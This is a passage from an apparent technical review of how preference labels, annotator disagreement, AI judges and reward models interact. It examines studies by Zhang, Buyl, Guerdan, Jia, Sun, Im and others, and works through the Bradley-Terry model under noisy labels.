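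Zhang and colleagues argue that the ideal judge would call a tie whenever people are likely to disagree. A developer who wants to know which output most people prefer might reasonably want a winner instead. The stronger objection to the judge picking winners is that it repeatedly favours the same kinds of output. On diverging pairs in which one output complied with a potentially harmful request and the other refused, it preferred compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. When both outputs refused, it preferred those that encouraged the user to seek professional help (77% wins, 12% losses) or offered some other solution (74% wins, 22% losses). Refusals that plainly stated an inability to comply won 22% of the time and lost 71%.

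Zhang and colleagues do not compare these rates with the annotators' votes on the same pairs, so the judge's choices may partly match the majority's. The result still matters to a developer who has chosen brief refusals, because the model will lose comparisons for following that policy.

Clarifying questions have a similar problem. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues on underspecified prompts, the AI judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to outputs that covered several interpretations and 6.94 to outputs that asked the user what they meant. If someone asks whether gold or silver is better for a gift, a model that asks who the gift is for would probably score lower than one that discusses several possible recipients, although asking might lead to better advice.

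The researchers then used their ratings-based reward model to look for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that an AI judge scores. They ranked the prompts by how much disagreement over the answers the model predicted, and read the top 50. In 21 of these, some outputs complied and others refused, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying output every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, one of the models asked for clarification, and the judge preferred a different model's output in five of the six.

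These counts show that the bias affects a real benchmark. The researchers did not report the same count for a random sample, so we cannot tell how well the reward model finds divisive prompts. The researchers recommend testing general ability only on prompts where people are likely to agree. This would stop a benchmark from penalising reasonable refusals, but the benchmark would then measure little about how models handle contested requests.

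### Comparing reward models with each other

Two reward models can learn from the same labels and still score an output differently. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, with the same settings and number of passes. The models' scores for the same answer to a question about who created Superman varied widely. The researchers attribute the variation mainly to limited preference data, since a reward model learns from far fewer examples than a language model does, and to randomness in training, which processes the examples in small random batches.

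Scores for a single answer exaggerate the disagreement, however, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores does not change its predictions. What matters is how much the difference between two outputs' scores varies across reward models:

Var(r_A − r_B) = Var(r_A) + Var(r_B) − 2 Cov(r_A, r_B)

If a model scores everything high, its scores for both answers rise together, which increases the covariance. If each answer's score has a variance of 4 across the ten models and the covariance is 3.5, the variance of the difference is 1. With zero covariance, it would be 8. Banerjee and colleagues' theory assumes that errors on different outputs are independent, so they would treat a harmless shift in all the scores as real uncertainty.

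One method uses the variance of the reward model's score to limit how far a policy can move from its starting point. Ordinary PPO penalises every departure from the starting policy at the same rate, while this method makes the penalty proportional to the variance. In a simulation with three possible answers, the worst answer had the least reliable score and could therefore score highest by chance. Training that ignored the variance produced a policy worse than the starting one 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for training that used it.

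They also trained 80 policies with each version of PPO for several combinations of language model and reward. The results varied less with the variance-based penalty, but a heavier penalty could explain much of the reduction. In some of these experiments, an AI judge gave a range of scores from 1 to 100, and they calculated the variance as the square of the range's width divided by 12. A range 20 points wide therefore has a variance of 33, which by their formula makes the penalty 33 times the ordinary one. Such a heavy penalty may barely let the policy change, which would make the results stable whether or not the variance identifies bad scores. Ordinary PPO with an equally heavy average penalty would be a fairer comparison.

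Comparing rankings avoids the problem that reward models score on arbitrary scales. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models based on Llama 3 ranked about 128,000 tokens and those based on Gemma about 256,000. The rankings differed greatly, even among models from the same developer, although nine of the ten models were in the top 20 on RewardBench.

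One of the Gemma models gave some of its highest scores, above 4, to the answers "LOVE", "felicity" and "HOPE". Its lowest-scoring answers included "killers" and "massacres", at −9.3, but also "pathologist" and "blacks", at nearly the same level. Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically gave low scores to references to identity groups, and suggested that training for harmlessness may have caused this. Such words appear often in the harmful outputs that annotators reject, so a reward model could come to penalise the words themselves.

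These ten reward models had different base models and training data, so their disagreement isn't just the random variation that Banerjee and colleagues studied. One-word answers also differ from the long outputs that reward models usually score. Most of the vocabulary consists of fragments, code and foreign words that no reasonable policy would output as an answer, so large differences in how two reward models rank these tokens may have little effect on training.

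Christian and colleagues also compared the models with people, using EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between the subjects of Wikipedia pages. They found some alignment. But they call the website's rankings "ground-truth" human preferences, which is too strong. The volunteers were self-selected, judged topics rather than answers to the prompt, and could rank only things that have a Wikipedia page. A reward model may disagree with them because it learned the preferences of different people, or because it was scoring answers to a prompt rather than comparing topics.

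### Changing the wording of the prompt

Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning should not change the ranking of the outputs. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests this. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four outputs that differed in style, such as how formal, concise or technical they were. Each output had a prompt written to suit it, and each prompt had two paraphrases. When the task was to define armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suitable for a workshop with teenagers.

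A reward model is consistent on a prompt if all three wordings put the four outputs in exactly the same order. The benchmark also measures how often the model prefers the matching output to one of the others, and how often it ranks the matching output first. Zhou and Li report these averages for some of the stronger models, where a "listwise" AI judge ranks all four outputs at once and a "pointwise" one scores them separately:

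| Model | Correct choice between two | Correct choice among four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3-8B), reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, listwise AI judge | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, listwise AI judge | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, pointwise AI judge | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, pointwise AI judge | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

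The 58.0% understates the consistency on individual pairs, because four outputs form six pairs and a change in any one of them makes the whole ranking inconsistent. If each pair changed independently, 58% would mean that about 91% of pairs kept their order across all three wordings. Some changes in order may also reflect slight differences in meaning between the paraphrases, which the researchers checked mainly with an automatic measure of similarity.

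A reward model can be perfectly consistent and still choose no better than chance. A model that ignored the prompt would rank the outputs identically for every wording and score 100% on consistency. But it would be right only half the time when choosing between two outputs, and a quarter of the time when choosing among four, because each output is correct for a quarter of the prompts.

The accuracy figures are more worrying for contested pairs, because many disagreements between annotators are about length or style. Even when the prompt indicates, at least indirectly, which style the user wants, the best reward model in this benchmark prefers the wrong one 30% of the time, so users may not be able to settle these disagreements by saying what they want. Accuracy drops to 49% when the model chooses among four outputs, which Zhou and Li see as a further weakness. But if errors were independent,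 70% accuracy against each of three rivals would give only 34%, so the errors must cluster on certain prompts.

The listwise judges chose almost as accurately as the reward model but seldom repeated a whole ranking. A small Qwen judge repeated only 1.6% of its rankings. Zhou and Li attribute this to the difficulty of choosing among 24 possible orders in one step. The pointwise judges were less accurate, probably in part because the benchmark counts tied scores as errors. When the small Qwen judge scored two outputs separately, it chose the correct one only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

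Language models wrote both the prompts and the outputs, so reward models might do better or worse on real requests. Zhou and Li also did not test whether a reward model that does well on the benchmark trains a better policy.

The ranking of reward models depends on the benchmark. On RMGAP, the Skywork-V2 model based on Qwen3-8B beats its Llama-3.1 counterpart by 70.0% to 68.0% when choosing between two outputs. On RewardBench 2, the Llama version leads by 84.1 to 78.4. Malik and colleagues also found that the best reward model depends on the policy being trained. If the two came from different lines of base models, the trained policy could perform much worse, even when the reward model had a high benchmark score.

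## Studies of unclear and conflicting criteria

The three readings of "helpful" that Ghafouri and colleagues describe (informative, supportive and actionable) can put the same outputs in different orders. Suppose a user has just lost their job. One output explains how unemployment benefits work. Another sympathises and adds that layoffs rarely reflect on the person. A third gives a bare list of things to do this week. Annotators could sensibly rank them like this:

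| Reading of "helpful" | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | Explanation | Sympathy | List |
| Supportive | Sympathy | List | Explanation |
| Actionable | List | Explanation | Sympathy |

If a third of annotators held each reading and always applied it, retesting them would show no inconsistency. But on any two of these outputs, two thirds of annotators would choose one and a third would choose the other, so two annotators picked at random would agree only 56% of the time. The majority labels would also form a cycle, with the explanation beating the sympathy, the sympathy beating the list and the list beating the explanation. Asking about each quality separately would probably remove most of this disagreement.

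Developers have sometimes deliberately left criteria open to interpretation. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of its data collection, in which crowdworkers largely used their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant. Anthropic hoped that data from a varied crowd would be about as valuable as a smaller dataset with more checking. OpenAI chose its annotators partly by how well they agreed with its researchers, which narrows the range of interpretations without writing down the preferred one.

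### Sorting pairs with 21 principles

Buyl and colleagues studied how much a written list of principles would settle without an annotator. They took 21 principles, including "be helpful", "reject cruelty", "avoid professional advice" and "protect free speech", from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up principles for a language model with input from the public. They gave GPT-4o one principle and one preference pair at a time and asked which output followed the principle better. GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders and could answer that neither output did. The pairs came from the test data of two safety datasets, with 2,354 from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF.

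Each pair then falls into one of three groups. There is a consensus if at least one principle favours an output and no principle favours the other. In the researchers' illustration, which uses only three principles, the answer "911" wins by consensus over "You should call the emergency telephone number". There is a conflict if two principles favour different outputs. For instance, "Take an aspirin" is the more helpful reply to someone in pain, but "See a doctor" is better at referring them to an expert. There is indifference if no principle favours either output, as there would be between two greetings that differ by a word.

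In one example of conflicting criteria from HH-RLHF, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some on a résumé and become a lawyer. One output offered to help fix the résumé. The other asked whether the résumé was bad because the user hadn't done the things listed on it. GPT-4o judged the offer more helpful and less threatening, but the question better at serving the common good and avoiding professional advice. The question is labelled as the human preference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose it, while DeepSeek-V3 chose the offer.

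Across the two datasets, the principles conflicted on about 15% to 20% of pairs and were either in consensus or indifferent on the other 80% to 85%. The principles settle only the consensus pairs, because indifference leaves the decision entirely to the annotator. The margin of error that Buyl and colleagues report for people on HH-RLHF is consistent with a consensus on about 1,200 pairs, or half of the test set. By that estimate, the 21 principles give no guidance on close to a third of the pairs.

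A longer list of principles would not necessarily work better. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles reduces indifference but creates new conflicts, while making them more specific removes conflicts but leaves more pairs that no principle covers.

### Choices against a consensus

The researchers then counted how often judges chose the output that the consensus was against, leaving out cases where the judge had no preference.

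| Judge | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| People, asked which output is more helpful | – | 20.0% |
| People, asked which output is safer | – | 14.0% |
| Two reward models fine-tuned on the dataset | 21.8% and 22.9% | 13.6% and 13.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model for the dataset | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
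| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Buyl and colleagues are too harsh in calling these choices arbitrary and treating the human rates as a sign that annotators use their freedom without principle. The annotators were not working from these 21 principles, so they broke no instruction by departing from them. A consensus may also rest on a single principle, such as "avoid professional advice", while the other 20 favour neither answer. None of the principles covers length or style, although these are among the most common reasons for annotators to disagree. Someone who picked the clearer of two harmless answers could easily be counted as choosing arbitrarily.

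The 28.9% is also close to the 27% of pairs on which Ouyang and colleagues' annotators disagreed with one another. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people disagree with GPT-4o's reading of the principles about as often as they disagree with each other. Some of the 28.9% will come from GPT-4o's mistakes. If it misjudged one consensus in ten, annotators who followed the principles perfectly would appear to violate them 10% of the time.

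Comparing the reward models with the annotators gives some indication of how much of the human rate is due to carelessness. A reward model can't learn mistakes that follow no pattern, so if some annotators pressed the wrong button, a model fitted to many labels should depart from the consensus less often than they do. On HH-RLHF, the reward models depart from it less often by six or seven percentage points. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the difference is only about one point. The remaining departures could be preferences that the annotators shared, or the reward models' own errors. These models matched the human labels on about 75% of HH-RLHF pairs and 78% to 79% of PKU-SafeRLHF pairs.

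GPT-4o's rate of under 1% is weak evidence that it follows principles well, because GPT-4o also judged which response each principle favoured. As Buyl and colleagues also explain, the rate mostly shows that GPT-4o gives consistent answers to "which follows this principle better?" and "which is better?" The rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 are less circular, though these models' judgements may resemble GPT-4o's for reasons unrelated to the principles.

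The lower human rate on PKU-SafeRLHF might reflect clearer instructions. Its annotators compared helpfulness and safety separately, and the safety rules ranked any output with none of 19 listed harms above any output with at least one. But the prompts and outputs also differ from those in HH-RLHF, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

### Which principle wins a conflict

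When two principles conflict, an annotator's choice shows which one prevailed, though not whether the annotator had either in mind. Buyl and colleagues calculated, for every pair of principles c and c′,

P(judge sides with c | c and c′ favour opposite outputs)

and used the Bradley-Terry model, with principles in place of outputs, to turn these shares into a weight for each principle.

On HH-RLHF, people gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle won every conflict. The researchers are troubled that free speech, a fundamental right in most legal systems, ranks so low. But their free speech principle tells the model not to censor even potentially harmful or offensive content, and the part of the dataset they used is about avoiding harm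 rather than being helpful.

To compare two judges, the researchers counted the share of principle pairs that the judges' weights put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 0%, reversed ones give 100%, and unrelated ones give about 50%. They took people's overall preferences as the baseline:

| Compared with people's overall preferences | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| People, asked which output is more helpful | – | 25.6% |
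| People, asked which output is safer | – | 32.1% |
| Reward model, Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Reward model, Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The PKU-SafeRLHF column allows a rough comparison between changing the question and changing the judge. Asking people which output was safer, instead of which was better overall, reordered their principles about twice as much as replacing them with a fine-tuned reward model did. Asking which was more helpful also had a larger effect than changing the judge, but that difference is less certain because each figure has a margin of about four points. The reward models had an advantage because they were trained on the overall preferences, and a judge trained on something else could differ far more.

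Buyl and colleagues also used the reward models to train two policies with RLHF, and report that people's priorities did not carry over to the policies. On HH-RLHF, the trained Llama-3 8B differed from people on 71.2% of principle pairs and the trained Mistral-7B on 43.9%, up from 69.0% and 39.1% before training. This is limited evidence about the effect of RLHF, because the researchers asked the policies to compare two outputs, while RLHF had trained them to write outputs. A policy could learn to write more cautious answers without getting better at judging them. Llama-3 also went against the consensus on about two thirds of HH-RLHF pairs, which is worse than chance and suggests that it handled the comparison task badly.

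### Several reasonable answers and one box to tick

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a person or an AI judge could reasonably give an item more than one rating. Most labelling tasks still require the rater to pick one. The researchers compare this forced choice with a "response set", in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable.

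An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out how a set of reasonable answers turns into a single vote:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of raters who, on careful reflection, would settle on each response set. E describes errors, such as overlooking a reasonable answer, and F describes how raters choose when they have to name one answer from a set. O is the share of votes for each option, which is what a normal dataset records. The model separates differences in interpretation (θ) from errors (E) and from the effect of having to name one answer (F).

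Take the gold and silver necklaces, and suppose that three quarters of annotators vote for the short answer. Two quite different populations could produce this vote without a single error:

| | Only the short answer is a reasonable choice | Only the long answer is | Either is | Votes for the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided annotators | 75% | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Mostly undecided annotators | 30% | 10% | 60% | 75% |

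In the second population, annotators who would accept either answer choose the short one three times in four. Their votes add 45 percentage points to the 30 from annotators who accept only the short answer, for a total of 75%. The two populations therefore produce the same vote totals, although only 25% of the divided annotators consider the long answer reasonable, compared with 70% of the undecided ones. Guerdan and colleagues prove that votes must lose this information whenever there are more possible response sets than options on the form, even if nobody makes mistakes.

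Annotators' errors can affect the vote less than the form does. If each undecided annotator had a 10% chance of marking the wrong set, with the mistakes split evenly between the other two sets, the vote for the short answer would fall only from 75% to 72.5%.

A developer can avoid the loss by adding options. For a question such as "Is this output toxic?", the developer can make the form complete by adding a "maybe" that raters must choose whenever both yes and no are reasonable. A tie option in a comparison isn't enough by itself, because an annotator may choose it when they think two outputs are equally good or when they think either could be better, depending on what the user meant. The label doesn't distinguish these cases unless the instructions specify which one a tie stands for.

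### How validation can pick the wrong judge

Developers usually check an AI judge against people before relying on it. They collect several human ratings for each item, reduce them to one majority label and choose the judge that matches these labels most often. With forced choices, this can penalise a judge for breaking ties differently from people.

An AI judge could match the undecided annotators' views on the necklace answers exactly and still fail the check. Such a judge would accept either answer in 60% of runs, but when forced to choose in those runs, it would pick the long answer three times in four. It would accept only the short answer in another 30% of runs, so it would choose the short answer 45% of the time overall (30 plus a quarter of 60). Its usual verdict would therefore be "long", while the majority label is "short". A cruder judge that never accepts the long answer would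 pass, although 70% of annotators consider the long answer reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks. According to the published version, the usual checks can select a judge that performs as much as 31% worse than the one chosen with response sets. This worst-case figure describes relative performance on the researchers' measures, not a 31% increase in the number of items the judge gets wrong.

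The earlier version gave a worst case of 34%, and its main example shows that such a figure can depend on assumptions about which labels raters would accept. Guerdan and colleagues used Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Raters had to choose a single answer, so nobody knew what share of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". The researchers tried several values for this share. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of raters would accept that label, and scored the judge by how often it made the same decision as the raters.

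| Assumed share who would also accept "toxic" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 10% | 66% | 26% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 84% |
| 40% | 42% | 100% |

The usual agreement rate selects Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every row. At 30%, its score is about a third lower than Mistral Small's, which seems to be the source of the 34%. At 0%, Mistral Small would be a very poor choice. Its scores look like those of a judge that calls nearly every comment toxic, which would be almost always wrong when few comments count as toxic and always right when all of them do. The example therefore shows that the best judge depends on information that forced choices leave out, but not that Mistral Small is better at recognising toxicity. A developer could replace the assumption with a measurement by asking a sample of raters for both kinds of answer.

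In the earlier version's simulations, agreement with the majority label became an unreliable guide to which judge would perform well when people and AI judges broke ties in opposite directions. Rater error mattered less, even when raters marked the wrong set 30% of the time. This is partly because the simulated errors affected only the human ratings, which are the same for every judge. The simulations also used the same error rate for all raters, but real annotators' error rates probably differ.

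Going from one to three human ratings per item improved the selection of judges more than any other change the researchers tried. But one rating per item on a form with an option for every response set worked as well as three on a form missing some of those options. Under the simulation's assumptions, rewriting the form could therefore cut labelling costs by two thirds.

### Stating the criterion

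If preference judgements are inconsistent because "better" is undefined, a judge should improve when given criteria. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, tested this on 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, the platform behind Chatbot Arena's user votes. They kept creative and everyday requests that did not call for technical accuracy, and dropped cases where the user found both answers bad.

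Users had named a winner in 78.8% of these comparisons. Two other people looked at 50 of them and found both answers acceptable in over 92%. The sample is small, and removing the "both bad" votes must have raised the figure, but the result suggests that many of these users were choosing between two adequate answers.

The researchers then showed GPT-4o each request with its two answers and had it write two sets of criteria, one favouring the first answer and one favouring the second. One set might ask for in-depth analysis and the other for brevity. Each comparison became two test questions with opposite correct answers. A judge that ignores the criteria gives the same verdict both times, so it scores exactly 50% across the two. Without criteria, the small model Qwen3-4B matched the user's choice 59.5% of the time and the opposite choice 40.5%.

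With the criteria, judges did far better. These are the results on topics that the researchers had kept out of training:

| Judge | Criteria favour the user's choice | Criteria favour the other answer | Criteria mostly favour the other answer, with some against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | 72.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 85.2% | 74.3% |
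| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 78.6% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to apply criteria | 97.0% | 97.5% | 93.5% |

The same judge can therefore correctly prefer either answer, depending on the instruction. Since only the instruction changes, this is good evidence that much of the disagreement on such pairs comes from leaving the criterion unstated.

The untrained judges remain less accurate when the criteria favour the answer the user rejected. The gap is about six points for GPT-4.1 and 12 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, and Jia and colleagues attribute it to popular preferences that the models learned during their own alignment. If so, a judge's usual preferences still affect its judgements even when it is instructed to set them aside. But only one user voted on each pair, so the rejected answer may not be the less popular one. GPT-4o may also have written weaker criteria for the rejected answer if that answer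 had fewer strengths to describe.

These accuracies are probably higher than a developer could expect in practice. GPT-4o wrote the criteria while looking at both answers, so they address differences that exist between the two. A person who writes criteria in advance can't do that. The last column is closer to ordinary use, because some criteria favour one answer and some favour the other, and the judge has to weigh them. GPT-4.1's accuracy falls to 72.1% in that column. The trained model's accuracy barely falls, but it was trained on criteria from the same source, with the same kinds of alteration.

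Accuracy also depends on whether the judge reads the two answers together or separately. The trained model in the table reads both at once. When Jia and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to score each answer separately, as an ordinary reward model does, its accuracy was 78.4% when the criteria favoured the user's choice and 76.0% when they favoured the other answer. They suggest that criteria such as "detailed" are relative, and that a judge can't easily say how detailed an answer is without another to compare it with.

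Changing the stated criterion can also reverse a ranking of models. Jia and colleagues used their trained judge to rank 12 language models by their answers to 522 everyday requests. DeepSeek-R1 came first when the criterion was detailed analysis and last when it was concise, easy-to-read answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from last to first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.83. A leaderboard that reports only which model is "better" also depends on a choice between such criteria, usually an undisclosed one.

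Still, the users must have had some tastes in common on subjective requests. Seven reward models that received no criteria matched their choices on 60% to 69% of the test pairs, which is well short of agreement but more than chance. The claim that people have no unified preferences on such requests therefore goes too far.

### Written principles and the reader's judgement

A written criterion still needs interpretation, because someone has to decide what it requires in each case. Buyl and colleagues take this objection from the philosophy of law. Ronald Dworkin argued that principles have weight and a judge must balance them against one another, whereas rules either apply or don't. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, held that even the rule of law requires some discretion. An instruction for balancing two principles would also need interpreting, as would any instruction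 for interpreting that one.

The objection applies to Buyl and colleagues' own method, as they acknowledge. They treat GPT-4o as an oracle for each principle, but deciding whether an output rejects cruelty can take judgement too. In one HH-RLHF conversation, a user asks about online dating to find a rich man to use for his money. One output cautions that this doesn't sound healthy or compassionate, and the other suggests a different use of the user's time. GPT-4o judged that "protect free speech" favours the cautious output. That may be right, since that output at least discusses the request, but another reader could as reasonably say that free speech is irrelevant to both. The pair would then have a different set of principles for and against each output.

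Some written criteria are more open to interpretation than others. The experts in *MKA* almost never disagreed on checks such as whether a computed value fell within a stated tolerance. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, AI judges matched experts less often on whether an output's execution was clear than on whether it met its requirements, probably because judging clarity takes more interpretation. Even precise criteria need weights when an output meets some and fails others, and choosing them requires another decision about what "better" should mean.

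## What a model learns from contradictory comparisons, in theory

When labels contradict each other, the reward model must still give each output a single score. With enough labels and a network flexible enough to fit them, the Bradley-Terry formula determines those scores.

### The score gap for a split vote

Suppose a share p of the labels on a pair favour output A. If A's score is higher than B's by d, the average loss per label is

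L(d) = −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss is σ(d) − p, so the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the share of labels:

d = log(p / (1 − p))

If 70% of labels favour A over B, the best reward gap between them is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A wider gap would reduce the loss on those labels but increase the loss on the other 30% by more.

The model learns a reward gap of 0.85 between A and B whether every annotator picks A 70% of the time or 70% of annotators always pick A. In both cases, labels from two different annotators match 58% of the time (0.7² plus 0.3²). If one annotator labelled the pair twice, the labels would match 58% of the time in the first case and every time in the second, so repeating comparisons could distinguish the two cases.

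Majority voting widens the gap. If three annotators label a pair and each picks A with probability 0.7, A wins the vote 78% of the time and the best gap rises to 1.29. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' MultiPref model had gaps about twice as large when they trained it on combined labels instead of every individual vote.

Comparisons alone can't set the scale of a model that predicts a mean and a spread for each output's quality, because doubling every mean and spread leaves its predictions of which output people will prefer unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, therefore add two labels for each output, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. With thresholds of 0 and 1, if 84% of people put an output above the low threshold and 50% put it above the high one,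 the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 2. In their experiments, however, the extra labels came from an external reward model or an AI judge, either of which gives each output one quality score. These scores can fix the scale but don't show how much people differ.

### Random mistakes

Now suppose that each label flips with probability ε, whatever the outputs contain. A label then favours A if the annotator preferred A and the label didn't flip, or preferred B and it did:

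p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). The majority's choice stays the same as long as ε is below one half, but its lead shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size.

| Labels flipped | Share for the short necklace answer | Labels needed on a near-even pair, relative to no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1 |
| 10% | 70% | 1.6 |
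| 20% | 65% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 60% | 6.25 |
| 40% | 55% | 25 |

The last column is 1/(1 − 2ε)². Chance variation in a share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead 0.4 times as large takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels. If 55% of people prefer A, about 400 labels put the lead two standard errors above zero. With 30% of labels flipped, about 2,500 are needed. The necklace pair needs 12 labels without flips and 96 with them, which is a larger ratio but far fewer labels.

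Flips also shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. At a 30% flip rate, the gap on a near-even pair falls to about 40% of its former size. If 99% of people prefer A, the gap falls from 4.6 to 0.83, which is 18% of its former size. A pair on which everyone agrees ends up with a gap of 0.85, the same as a pair with a 70–30 split and no flips.

### When the Bradley-Terry model is needed

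Since random mistakes preserve the order of the scores, developers may not need accurate gaps between them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that order is enough. A developer who wants the best of several outputs can use any scores that rank them correctly. The researchers propose replacing the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier, which takes one output at a time and predicts whether it was chosen or rejected. They tested both approaches in over 12,000 runs and report that the classifier works well.

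Picking the best of several outputs requires only the order of their scores, but RLHF with a penalty also uses the gaps between them. By the earlier formula for the best policy, a gap of d multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by e^(d/β). If a policy starts out writing A and B equally often and β is 0.5, a gap of 0.85 raises A's share to 84%. If 30% of the labels flip, the gap falls to 0.32 and A's share reaches only 66%. A developer could lower β to compensate, but flips compress some gaps more than others, so no single β would restore them all.

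Sun and colleagues also ask why the Bradley-Terry model works on preference data, where an output typically appears in only one comparison. That makes about N/2 comparisons for N outputs, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Chatbot Arena, by contrast, compared 130 language models over 1.7 million times, which gave each model more than 26,000 comparisons on average. With so few comparisons per output, a reward model can only succeed by giving similar outputs similar scores. In practice, the share p is therefore usually a share of labels across many pairs that the network represents similarly.

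A network can provably learn the true preference probabilities if scores vary smoothly with an output's features. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on its error shrinks in proportion to n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of comparisons, s measures smoothness and d is the number of features. With s = 2 and ten features, halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. Language models use thousands of features, too many for the bound to give practical guidance.

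Their guarantee for the order of the scores is also hard to apply. It assumes that annotators are more likely to be right when the true gap is larger, and never more likely to be wrong than right. The learned model must also match almost all of the labels. If both of the bound's error parameters are set to 0.05, for example, the model must match 99.75% of labels, and annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on nearly all pairs. The bound then guarantees a correct order on at most 75% of pairs. In a worked example in the full version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), annotators label only about 67.5% of pairs correctly. The guarantee would not cover that example or data like Ouyang and colleagues', in which annotators disagreed on 27% of pairs.

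The full version also suggests comparing outputs to different prompts, which differ more in quality on average, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. But wide gaps are harder to measure. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probability changes the gap by 0.04 when opinion is evenly split, and by about 0.5 when 98% of people agree.

### How much noise a policy can tolerate

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study label flips in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They assume that prompts fall into two clusters, each with a different one-word correct response, and that the network's internal representations of prompts in the same cluster point in similar directions. They also assume that labels flip independently with probability ε and that training stops after a limited number of steps, while the loss is still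 within a constant factor of its starting value.

Let N be the number of training examples, d the number of dimensions in the representations, and γ a measure of how tightly each cluster is concentrated. Their main result requires the clusters to point in sufficiently different directions, and the flip rate to satisfy

ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

With high probability, the share of new pairs that the policy puts in the wrong order is then at most

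c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

for some constant c. The flip rate doesn't appear in this second formula, so noise below the limit does not weaken the guarantee. The number of examples needed does grow with noise, at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), which contains the same factor as the calculation for a single pair. At a flip rate of one half, the policy is wrong half the time.

How tightly the prompts cluster matters a great deal. With 512 dimensions, the exponential factor is about 10⁻¹⁵ for γ = 1 but 0.47 for γ = 1/8, which guarantees almost nothing. In simulations with these values, tighter clusters kept accuracy up under more noise. Im and Li saw a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that did or did not express a given behaviour. Accuracy held up better for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average representations of the two groups of statements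 were 18.3 units apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were 5.1 units apart.

These results explain how a policy can learn from very noisy labels when the right answer is easy to distinguish, but two sensible replies about necklaces are much less likely to form separate clusters. The theory also does not cover methods such as PPO, in which the policy writes new outputs during training.

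The proof is also limited because it assumes independent flips. Im and Li remark that their theorem should hold with the average flip rate if the rate varies between examples. That can't be true for every pattern of errors, because some patterns teach the model a different rule.

### Errors that follow a pattern

Suppose two judges compare pairs of outputs in which one output really is better, and the worse output is longer in 30% of pairs. The first judge errs at random on 30% of pairs. The second errs on exactly the pairs where the worse output is longer, which means it always picks the longer output.

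| | Errs at random | Picks the longer output |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
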